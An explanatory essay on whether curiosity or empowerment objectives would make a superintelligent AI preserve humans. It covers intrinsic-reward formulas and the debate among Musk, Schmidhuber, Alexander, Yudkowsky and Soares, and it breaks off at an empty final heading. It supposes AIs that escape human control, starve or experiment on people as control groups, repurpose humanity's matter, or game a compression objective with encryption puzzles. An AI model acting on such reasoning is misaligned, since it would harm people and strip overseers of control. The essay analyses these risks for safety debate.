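# Would curiosity or empowerment objectives lead artificial agents to preserve humans?

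## What curiosity and empowerment mean for an artificial agent

Curiosity and empowerment are two kinds of goal that researchers give to artificial agents, either instead of a particular task or in addition to one. A curiosity goal rewards an agent for learning about its surroundings, or simply for encountering something new, while an empowerment goal rewards it for having influence over what happens next. Both ideas belong to the study of exploration, which concerns what a machine should do when it has no task, or when it succeeds at its task too rarely to learn from.

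Both ideas have since entered the debate about very capable AI. Some people hope that an AI driven by curiosity would keep humanity because humans are interesting. Others would give an AI the goal of increasing human empowerment, meaning people's capacity to affect their world. "Curiosity" and "empowerment" are everyday words, but a machine has to compute them, and each can refer to several different computations. "Preserving humans" is also ambiguous, since humanity could survive an event that kills almost everyone now alive.

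### Agents, rewards and the trouble with rare success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score. The system is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent is in some *state* (where it is, what surrounds it) and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the *reward*. Often the agent receives only an *observation*, which shows part of the state, such as a camera image. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward "defines the goal of the agent".

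Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over time goes up. That total usually discounts the future:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

All this works well when rewards come often. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues put an agent in a maze from the video game Doom, with nine rooms connected by corridors. The agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room, even the best route takes about 350 steps. An agent that starts there and moves at random will usually collect nothing, so it can't learn which moves were better. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is notorious for them. Its rewards are hundreds of steps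 apart even under ideal play, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. Suppose a model gets 1 when its final answer to a mathematics problem exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise. If it almost never produces the right answer, it may never get anything to learn from.

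The usual remedy is to add a second reward, one that depends on the agent's own learning or control and not on the task:

rₜ = rₜᵉ + η rₜⁱ

The *e* stands for extrinsic (the reward for the task) and the *i* for intrinsic. The factor η sets the weight of the intrinsic part, and designers can let it shrink over time, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Used this way, curiosity is a means to some other goal. Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, grants in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that many systems exist to solve problems set by somebody else.

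The formula also works without the extrinsic term. Pathak and colleagues gave an agent playing Super Mario Bros no reward from the game, only curiosity, and it still learned to cross a significant portion of the first level. An AI with curiosity as its lasting goal would always have an extrinsic term of zero and an η that never shrinks.

### What a curious agent gets paid for

The oldest and simplest curiosity reward is *prediction error*. The agent carries a model that takes the current state and action and predicts what will come next. The reward is the size of the miss. In the version that Pathak and colleagues use, it is

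rₜⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ(s) is a list of numbers summarising the state, φ̂ is the model's prediction of that list, and the double bars measure the distance between the two. This reward pays the agent for being wrong. The choice of φ matters a great deal. If the agent had to predict raw pixels, leaves moving in a breeze would keep paying forever, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues therefore learn a φ that retains only what helps to work out which action the agent took, and the leaves mostly drop out.

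Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen too few similar cases. The outcome may be random. The model may lack necessary information or be too simple. Training may also have failed to find a good model even though one existed. Only error from the first cause is a useful guide to exploration, but the formula adds up all four.

*Learning progress* pays for improvement in place of error. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, write it in its barest form:

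eₙ − eₙ₊₁

This is the agent's error about some event before a new piece of information, minus its error about the same event afterwards. Schmidhuber's version swaps the predictor for a compressor, a program that stores the agent's whole history in as few bits as it can:

rⁱ(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

Here h is the history up to time t+1, p(t) is the old compressor, p(t+1) is the improved one, and C counts the bits each needs. Both must compress the same history for the comparison to be meaningful. If the old compressor needs 1,000 bits and the new one needs 940, the agent's reward is 60. Schmidhuber's example of a large reward is the discovery of Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that compresses the record of many falling apples. His examples of no reward are a dark room, which the agent can soon predict perfectly, and a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to predict.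 By this definition, something is interesting as long as the agent is still getting better at compressing it, so whether it is interesting depends on the particular learner.

*Information gain* looks at beliefs. The agent holds a set of hypotheses θ about how its world works, with a probability on each, and every observation shifts those probabilities. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, define the reward as the expected size of the shift:

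E [ KL( p(θ | ξₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ‖ p(θ | ξₜ) ) ]

The symbol ξₜ stands for the agent's history so far, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an agent thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, and an observation shows which one is true. The probability of the true hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 1, so the gain is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. If the agent instead watches the toss of a coin it already knows is fair, it cannot predict the result, but the result doesn't change its beliefs about the coin, so the gain is zero. Information gain therefore rewards an observation only if it changes the agent's beliefs, however surprising the observation is.

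Learning progress and information gain are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues show that, for an idealised learner, compression progress is the same divergence as information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped, and they found no significant difference between the two in their experiments. In practice, they differ in what a designer has to measure. Schmidhuber's reward requires the performance of a real, possibly imperfect learner before and after learning, while information gain requires a full set of beliefs, which nobody can compute exactly for large models.

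*Novelty seeking* is cruder and much easier to compute. Where the agent can count its visits, a common choice is

rⁱ = β / √N(s)

with N(s) the number of visits to state s and β a scaling factor. With β at 1, the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays a half and the hundredth a tenth. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use a variant, the negative logarithm of how large a share of its time the agent has spent in the state. Either way the reward pays for rarity, whether or not there is anything to learn. Counting breaks down when no two states are ever quite alike, as with camera images, so Bellemare and colleagues infer a "pseudo-count" from how much a model's probability for an image rises after one more sight of it. With that bonus their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier agents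 had scored close to zero.

These rewards can favour very different behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined device whose alarm is equally likely to ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display lit, and button presses produce digits and colours according to a partly random rule that the agent already knows.

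Inspection immediately yields 1 bit of information gain, while the first press in play mode yields none. A reward for surprising observations, a form of prediction error, favours play because the colours stay unpredictable however long the agent watches. The count-based novelty bonus also favours play, at least on runs of 64 steps or more, because a lit display keeps producing a wider range of observations than a dark one.

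### Empowerment

Not all researchers define "curiosity" the same way. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort 24 intrinsic objectives into three families. Curiosity covers prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress. Entropy rewards visits to rarely seen states, so it includes most of what other authors call novelty. Competency concerns what the agent can reliably bring about, and includes empowerment.

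Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They were looking for one measure that would suit any creature or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. They noticed that the same advice, which they summarise as "keep your options open", often turns up in different settings. In a chess-like game, the player with more available moves has an advantage, and money is useful to somebody who has not yet decided what to buy.

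To turn this into a number they borrowed the idea of a communication channel from information theory. A channel has a sender and a receiver, and its *capacity* is the most information that can get through, in bits. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the message and its own sensor reading some steps later as what arrives. The information that gets through is the mutual information between the two,

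I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the later reading, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different things might happen. The second subtracts whatever stays uncertain even to somebody who knows the actions. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take over every possible way of choosing the actions:

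𝔈ₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s)

The subscript n is the number of steps the agent takes, and p is a probability distribution over action sequences. Many later papers use the resulting state of the world instead of the agent's sensor reading, which makes no difference when the agent can observe the whole state.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. For example, suppose a person in a locked room of four cells can reach any of them in the time allowed. Uncertainty about where the person ends up is greatest when all four cells are equally likely, and it is then log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each route leads to one known cell, so no uncertainty remains once the route is known. The person therefore has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the door is unlocked and the person can also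 reach four more cells beyond it, empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the person can't move, there is only one outcome, and empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Death also reduces empowerment to 0 because, as Klyubin and colleagues explain in a footnote about predators, all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead.

Because the measure is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit, so going from 4 cells to 8 adds as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

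Empowerment depends on predictable outcomes as well as varied ones. If the floor were so slippery that every step landed the person in a random cell, the person might visit all eight and still have no empowerment, because their choice of steps would not affect where they ended up. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this by comparing the formulas. A prediction-error reward increases with H(S′ | A), the uncertainty that remains when the action is known, whereas empowerment subtracts it.

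An agent's empowerment depends on how far ahead one looks and on what the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues calculate that on an endless open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 cells in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits). When they add a box that the agent can push, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent now controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent's sensor does not detect the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. On the alarm machine, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment at each display step when the display is active, because the button decides which digit comes up, and 0 bits when the display is dark.

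### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment in the 2005 sense measures what an agent *could* do. The maximum in the formula is used to score a state, and the survey *Empowerment* (2013) states explicitly that the action probabilities that achieve it need not resemble anything the agent will actually do. Taking the maximum can change the score considerably. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses evenly among them, it rarely takes the one action with a different effect, and the mutual information is under a tenth of a bit. The capacity is a full bit, reached when the action probabilities make the two effects equally likely.

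*Effective empowerment* leaves out the maximum and uses the agent's actual behaviour instead. In the room with the unlocked door, somebody who only ever walks among the four inner cells, choosing evenly, has 2 bits of effective empowerment, and somebody who always sits in the same chair has none. Both have 3 bits of empowerment in the original sense, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls potential empowerment. In the paper's example, a hiker maximising potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where every trail is available, and stays there, while a hiker maximising effective empowerment sets off down a different trail each time.

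The two are easy to run together. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define effective empowerment as

E(s; π) = I(A₀, …, A_H₋₁; S_H | S₀ = s)

with H now the number of steps, no maximum, and everyone following their actual policies. To explain it they compare two people in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key, and say that the key gives its owner more effective empowerment even if the owner chooses not to leave. That describes potential empowerment better than it does their formula, under which an unused key adds nothing. Part of the reason effective empowerment turns up so often is practical. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises the potential kind in large, continuous environments, whereas researchers have been doing so with the effective kind and its relatives for years.

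### Whose empowerment

The formula needs an agent whose actions go in at one end, and it can be any agent. Under *self-empowerment* the AI's reward is its own empowerment, and it looks for states in which its own actions can make the most difference. Under *human empowerment* the reward is the empowerment of one or more people. The AI then chooses its policy to make

E [ 𝔈(s₀) + γ𝔈(s₁) + γ²𝔈(s₂) + … ]

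as large as possible, with 𝔈 computed for the person. An AI of this kind that found someone in the locked room would gain by opening the door, because the person's score would go from 2 bits to 3. An AI that wanted the extra cells for itself might open the same door. The difference shows when the two interests part, say when the AI's best position is in the doorway and the person cannot get past.

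A person's empowerment therefore depends on what the AI is going to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) accounts for this by fixing the robot's policy first, treating the robot as part of the environment, and then measuring how much the human's actions could influence. It also covers a rival measure of human power that starts from the goals a person can reach. Yang and colleagues train an assistant whose reward at every step is its user's effective empowerment. They also measure this for a *bystander*, a person whom the assistant affects but does not serve, and leave it out of the reward.

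### Four things "preserving humans" can mean

In the weakest sense, preserving humans means that *some humans survive*. A few thousand people would be enough, even if they were all born long after everyone alive today had died.

A stronger sense is that *the people now alive survive*. This covers about eight billion particular people and excludes anyone born later. As long as these people live, some humans survive, but humans could also survive after these people have died.

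A third sense is that *people live well*. People have long disagreed about what makes a life go well, and the phrase doesn't settle the question, but on any view a person can be alive and miserable. This sense also doesn't specify how many people there are, so it could be met even if only a small remnant of humanity were left, provided they lived well.

The last is that *people keep control of their lives*, so that their own choices, individual and collective, still determine what happens to them. Someone can have this control and still live badly by choosing badly, and on some views at least, someone with every comfort but no say still lives well. People can also lose control without being in danger. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms and the best hours. The manager's colleagues are as healthy as before, but they find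 it harder to arrange their own work. A slow loss of this kind across a whole society is called "gradual disempowerment".

Of the quantities above, human empowerment comes nearest to measuring control. It measures, in bits, how many different outcomes a person can bring about by choosing different actions. An increase from 2 bits to 3 doesn't indicate whether the person is happier. The formula also gives 0 both for a dead person and for a living person whose actions change nothing, so a fall to 0 does not by itself show whether someone has died or has lost control over their life.

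## The case that a curious AI would keep humanity

The best-known version of this argument comes from Elon Musk. In July 2023 he introduced his AI company, xAI, in a talk on Twitter Spaces and said that its purpose was to understand the universe. According to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person. Musk guessed that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system were, all combined, less interesting than humanity.

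An AI that wants to learn would have less to learn from if it exchanged a civilisation for bare rock, so the argument doesn't require the AI to be kind or to accept any duty towards people. But Musk didn't say how to measure interest, and he compared humanity with the solar system as it is now, not with whatever a superintelligence might build there.

### Curiosity in place of a moral code

Musk preferred this approach to writing a moral code into the AI. He explained part of his reasoning to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026, on the first episode of the podcast *The Builders*, which Allen (2026) previewed in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*. An edited Chinese translation, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), includes his example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the astronauts to a monolith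 and to hide it from them. Killing them satisfies both orders, because HAL can then deliver their bodies without their learning about the monolith. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie or to accept contradictions.

That is a good reason to avoid conflicting orders but a weaker reason to choose curiosity, because an AI with curiosity as its only goal could be consistent and still treat people badly. The case that a curious AI would keep humanity therefore depends mostly on the claim that humans are interesting.

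Musk later restated that claim to Isaacson, saying that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see what it becomes, and that a future in which humans live on many planets is far more interesting than a universe without them. Comparing two futures, rather than people with rocks as he had in 2023, gives the AI a reason to let humanity grow and change, not only to keep some humans alive.

He also suggested, half-jokingly, that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it will presumably switch off dull simulations, so the important thing is not to become boring. This fits the rest of his argument, in which people are safe as long as something more powerful finds them interesting.

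By December 2026 Musk was no longer relying on curiosity alone, if he ever had been. He told the Tablet magazine podcast *God Coded* that people should defend freedom of action, thought and speech, along with reward for merit, and should find ways to instil those values in AI. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another edited translation, he also praised a proposal he heard years ago at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. It would give AI the goal of maximising the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, so long as nobody harms others, which is much closer to human empowerment than to curiosity.

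### The comparison with chimpanzees

Musk often compares the future relationship between AI and people to the one between people and chimpanzees, both to alarm and to reassure.

In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk used humans' treatment of other primates as a warning about AI. He said that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats, and that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. In April 2023, he used the comparison more hopefully, telling Tucker Carlson, then of Fox News, that humans could hunt down every chimpanzee but don't, because they are glad that chimpanzees exist and try to protect their habitats. For a similar reason, he argued, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, since they are an interesting part of it.

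Musk used the chimpanzee comparison again in the 2026 interviews, but gave a different reason for sparing them. When Isaacson asked whether people would end up taking orders from machines, Musk replied that a superintelligence would probably not care about us, just as humans mostly leave chimpanzees in their habitat and don't manage their daily lives. On *God Coded* he imagined a superintelligence following the wars and alliances of nations as a field researcher follows rival groups of chimpanzees, recording how they attack one another and make up a few days later.

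Being interesting and being ignored protect a species in different ways. A field researcher wants the chimpanzees to be there next year. Someone who doesn't care about them leaves them alone only until the land is useful for something else, which is how the apes in Musk's 2018 version lost their forests. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), Musk suggested that aliens may not have contacted us because they find us too primitive. He compared them to people on a boat who pass an island of chimpanzees, take one look and sail on. If he is right, a very advanced mind could find humans interesting only briefly.

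The comparison with chimpanzees is evidence that a much more intelligent species can have the power to exterminate another and not use it. It is weaker evidence that curiosity is the reason. People who protect chimpanzees often do so out of sympathy, and the laws that protect the animals rest on moral views that a purely curious AI might not share.

### What Musk expects to survive

In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years and that within ten years humans would no longer run the world, as Novak (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*. He was still worried about the risks, but his "philosophical conclusion" had moved from fear to optimism, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

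He told Isaacson that, emotionally, he would like humans to keep control permanently. But he doubted anyone could give orders to an AI thousands or millions of times more intelligent than a person, and thought such an AI would end up controlling itself. In another interview, he said he wanted humans to be "along for the ride", or "at least there".

Musk's argument therefore supports only the weakest sense of preservation, that some humans survive. He hopes for more than that, and on the podcast *God Coded* he named his favourite future as the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs look after people and help them flourish. But he doesn't derive that future from curiosity, and a researcher can find a colony fascinating without making it happy. The argument also doesn't single out the people now alive, because later generations could be just as interesting. Musk doesn't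 treat even survival as assured, since he said on the same podcast that the chance of superintelligence killing all or nearly all humans is not zero.

He also thinks people are worth keeping as a safety net for civilisation, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans have shown that they can survive on Earth. An AI that cared about its own long-term survival might accept this argument even if it had no curiosity, at least until it had built a better backup.

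### Schmidhuber's version

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had spent decades building curious agents before Musk's proposal, reached a similar conclusion. Musk proposes curiosity as a way to make AI safer, while Schmidhuber expects very capable AIs to be curious because curiosity is part of how a good learner improves.

Schmidhuber's agent earns its reward by finding patterns that compress its history, and life and civilisation look like excellent material for it. They are full of events, many of which follow patterns, whereas little happens in his dark room and his screen of white noise has no patterns to find. Grammar, family resemblance, trade and the rules of chess all let a learner describe many separate observations more briefly. *Driven by Compression Progress* extends the same account to art, music and jokes, which people make partly to give one another the pleasure of finding such patterns.

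In interviews Schmidhuber has said that superintelligent AIs would be fascinated by life, and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they understood them. This time limit follows from his formula, which rewards an agent only while its understanding improves, so a civilisation that fascinated one AI could bore its successor.

Schmidhuber also expects that advanced AIs will later be interested mainly in other advanced AIs, much as people are interested mainly in other people, and that most of them will leave for space, where most of the resources are. Their lack of interest in humans would then protect humans. This resembles Musk's jungle, except that the more powerful species has mostly left.

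### The argument in steps

Musk and Schmidhuber don't set out their reasoning as premises. Put together, it needs something like the following:

1. The AI's lasting goal is to learn about the world. *(Empirical: it depends on what training produces.)*
2. The AI is good at pursuing that goal, and it gives weight to what it could learn later as well as now. *(Empirical.)*
3. Living humans still have something to teach it. *(Empirical, though the answer also depends on which curiosity formula the AI follows.)*
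4. It could not learn the same things without them, say from records, simulations or some substitute. *(Empirical.)*
5. What it can learn only from living humans is worth more to it than what it could learn by putting their land, energy and materials to another use. *(Empirical.)*
6. An agent that is good at pursuing a goal picks the course of action that it expects to serve the goal best. *(True more or less by definition.)*
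7. So the AI keeps humans alive for as long as all of this remains true.

Musk's comparison with the planets is an argument for the fifth premise, and Schmidhuber's theory is mostly an argument for the third. Neither has much bearing on the fourth. Musk seems to assume that an AI interested in humanity would need real humans.

The comparison in the fifth premise has a simple form. Let U be the learning that only living humans can provide, added up over the future with later learning discounted, and let R be the learning that the AI would gain by using their resources for something else. It keeps humans if

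U > R

The argument requires only that a curious AI find humans more interesting than the best alternative use of the space and resources they take up, not that it find them the most interesting thing in the universe.

Patience matters a good deal. If humans teach the AI a steady amount u each year, then

U = u + γu + γ²u + … = u / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this comes to 100u, so the AI would give up humans only for an alternative worth more than a hundred years of what they teach it. With γ at 0.9, the figure drops to 10u, so a less patient curious AI could destroy humanity for a much smaller discovery.

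### Why the premises might be true

People are hard to predict, but a learner can partly understand why. There are about eight billion of them, each with a different history, and they react to one another. They also react to predictions. Somebody who hears a forecast of their own behaviour can set out to prove it wrong. This unpredictability alone would make people a source of reward for an AI rewarded for prediction error. An AI rewarded for learning progress also needs patterns it can discover, and human behaviour has them in languages, markets, friendships and feuds.

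People also keep producing new things, and here Schmidhuber's formula gives the argument more support than Musk's wording does. Suppose the AI has a fixed record of humanity, and its compressor improves n times. Its rewards from that record are

[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + … = C(p₀, h) − C(pₙ, h)

All the middle terms cancel. Since a compressed record cannot take up fewer than zero bits, the total cannot exceed C(p₀, h), the record's compressed size at the start. A record that starts at 1,000 bits can yield at most 1,000 bits of reward, however long the AI studies it. An archive of a dead civilisation can therefore provide only limited reward, though the limit may be enormous. A living civilisation keeps adding to the record, but the additions provide more reward only if they contain patterns that are new to the AI. Whether they would keep doing so is a separate and much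 harder question.

Extinction is also permanent. When the last speaker of a language dies, linguists can still study the recordings, but they can't ask what an odd sentence meant or whether another would have sounded wrong. An AI that destroyed humanity would likewise have only the records people left. Keeping people leaves the choice open, which is valuable to an AI that is unsure how much it has left to learn. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that humans have nothing more to teach it and a 1% chance that they have 10,000 units' worth. The expected value is 100 units. If keeping them while it finds out means giving up 5 units, a curious AI should keep them, even though it is nearly certain they have nothing more to teach. This argument no longer applies once the AI has found out whether they do.

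Finally, preserving people would take only a small share of the resources available to an AI that can work in space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Musk told *God Coded* that machines using even a small part of the Sun's energy could have a quadrillion times the intelligence of all human brains combined. If he is anywhere near right, such an AI would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, and a very modest interest in people would be enough to make U larger than R. This holds only if the AI has easy access to the rest of the solar system, and only if the space and energy people use are the only drawbacks to keeping them. Early on, the AI might have only Earth's resources, and people might still be able to switch it off.

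## The case that curiosity would not protect people

Critics have raised two objections to Musk's argument. Scott Alexander grants that an AI might find people fascinating, but asks what it would then do to them. If this is the only problem, humans survive, though perhaps in conditions nobody would choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would hardly ever need people, because some other use of the same matter and energy would satisfy its curiosity better. If they are right, humans probably don't survive.

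### How researchers treat what interests them

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Musk within the month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shared Musk's unease about building one culture's morality into AI, and he thought understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it wasn't the whole safety plan. But he objected that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their curiosity seldom benefits the flies.

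He suggests that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happens.

An AI that maximizes information gain could have a reason to starve some people and keep others well fed as a control group. Suppose it gives equal odds to two hypotheses: that hungry people invent as much as well-fed people, and that they invent much less. While everyone is well fed, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the AI learns nothing about the question by watching. Starving half the population would settle it, which is worth 1 bit, and the formula for information gain subtracts nothing for the hunger. The AI has a reason to keep some people well fed for comparison, but no reason to make them the majority.

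An AI might also take an interest in the wrong aspects of humans. Alexander imagines that the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture can be explained by a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

As in Musk's example of a field researcher watching chimpanzees fight and make up, some facts about a society are visible only if nobody interferes. An AI that wanted to see what humanity becomes would therefore ruin its study by confining everyone. But it could leave one population alone and experiment on another. When human scientists forgo a revealing but cruel experiment that curiosity alone would lead them to run, it is usually because they, or an ethics committee, care about the subject.

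Laboratories keep breeding fruit flies for as long as the flies are useful, so Alexander's comparison leaves the weakest sense of preservation standing and even lends it some support. It removes the grounds for expecting people to live well or to control their lives. It also offers nothing special to the people now alive, since an experimenter can breed replacements. (Alexander separately doubts that the AI's interest would last, that it would need living bodies, and that anyone could train an AI to be curious in the right way.)

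He would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Musk could order such an AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, an option nobody would have if curiosity were the AI's basic goal.

### A better use for the same atoms

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they replace curiosity and truth with symmetry, which nobody has warm feelings about. They think "truth" sounds so nice that people expect other nice things to come with it.

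Suppose a superintelligence cares about symmetry. Somebody might argue that it would spare humans, whose left and right sides match and who also make a great many car wheels. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in steps, conceding a little more each time:

1. The atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and the atoms in a civilisation could form factories that produce symmetrical objects faster than people do. The AI therefore has no reason to keep any humans.
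2. Suppose its idea of symmetry is so peculiar that nothing beats a human being. The people now alive are still not the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical one repeatedly, or to engineer a new kind, so it has no reason to keep the present population.
3. Suppose it does keep humans of some sort. Letting them run around is an expensive way to store them, and more would fit in something like a farm. The AI has no reason to let them live well or make their own choices.

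Chickens illustrate the later steps, even though the first doesn't apply to them. Hens are the most efficient way humans have to make eggs, so there are plenty of hens. But farmers replaced the hens of a thousand years ago, which laid too slowly, with faster layers. Other breeders wanted meat, and some modern chickens grow breasts so heavy that they cannot walk. Factory farm managers, who care mainly about the number of eggs, keep hens in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Cattle farmers often know their animals better, but they still don't let the cattle choose their mates, because breeding affects profits. Farm animals may also stop being useful. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

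Some people press farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens. A desire for eggs would never have produced that pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could likewise have a further motive for treating people well, but the motive would have to be about people. They make the same complaint about xAI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, where they argue that happy, healthy, free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths.

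For U > R to hold, humanity has to teach an AI more than the best alternative use of its resources would, not just more than bare planets and asteroids. If a thousand other arrangements of Earth's matter were each as likely as human civilisation to teach the AI the most, humanity's chance would be 1 in 1,001. The real chances aren't equal, since humanity is a much richer subject than most arrangements of matter. But a superintelligence could design its alternatives to be instructive, which humanity was not designed to be.

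Curiosity gives an AI a reason to preserve humans that symmetry doesn't. An AI can calculate how symmetrical an object will be before making it, but it can't know what a subject will teach it until it has learned it, and facts about humans are unavailable anywhere else. However, the usual curiosity formulas don't give information extra weight because of its subject. A bit about a family feud counts the same as a bit about the weather on Neptune, so an AI with plenty of other things to learn could lose irreplaceable facts about humans and still satisfy its objective.

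### Puzzles made to order

Yudkowsky had already put a more exact version of this objection to Schmidhuber in person. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber gave a talk titled "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor" (The New Atlantis, 2009). He proposed progress in compression as the goal for an AI and expected it to lead to science and art. In a 2016 lecture, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky recalled telling him that a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key would score higher than science and art.

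Suppose the device prints a million 1s, encrypted with a secret 256-bit key. The AI's old compressor finds no pattern in the printout, so storing it takes about a million bits. Then the device displays the key. The improved compressor can replace the printout with the key, a decryption program and the instruction "a million 1s", which together might take 10,000 bits. By Schmidhuber's formula, the AI has earned about 990,000 bits of reward. The device can repeat this tomorrow with a new key. Even a superintelligence couldn't find the key in advance by trying all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

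This weakens the argument that a living civilisation is worth more than an archive because it keeps adding to the record. The device adds to the record much faster, and every addition contains a pattern the AI is certain to find.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* turns the exchange into a general pattern. Let G be the goal that programmers give an AI, and V what they actually value. Among the plans they can think of, π₁ ("do art and science") scores highest on G, and it is good by V as well, so they are satisfied. But the AI searches a longer list of plans, and one of them, π₀, has

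E[G | π₀] > E[G | π₁]

even though it is worthless or harmful by V. Here π₀ is the encryption device. If the programmers forbid it, the AI may simply move on to the most similar plan that they haven't forbidden.

Steve Rayhawk raised nearly the same objection in 2009, as Looks reports in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). In his version, a program expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent later learns the seed. Looks worked out when learning the seed would bring little or no reward. If the agent's formula ignores computing time, the agent can count the sequence as compressed before it knows the seed, since a short program could try every seed until one fits. Learning the seed then adds nothing. If the formula includes a small, logarithmic penalty for computing time, the gain is at most about log n bits. But Schmidhuber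 meant his formula for learners with limited computing power, and for them the gain can be enormous.

Looks proposed weighting the reward by subject matter, so that an agent would get no reward for such sequences but some for books or pictures of faces. That would favour humanity, but only because the designers had built an interest in human things into the goal. The AI might still find a source of faces that takes fewer resources than eight billion free people.

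Other curiosity formulas are less vulnerable to this device. An agent rewarded for information gain, for example, can learn at most the 256 bits of the key from the million-bit printout. But Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would give an extremely high score to something people would find very boring.

### Keeping a record of humanity

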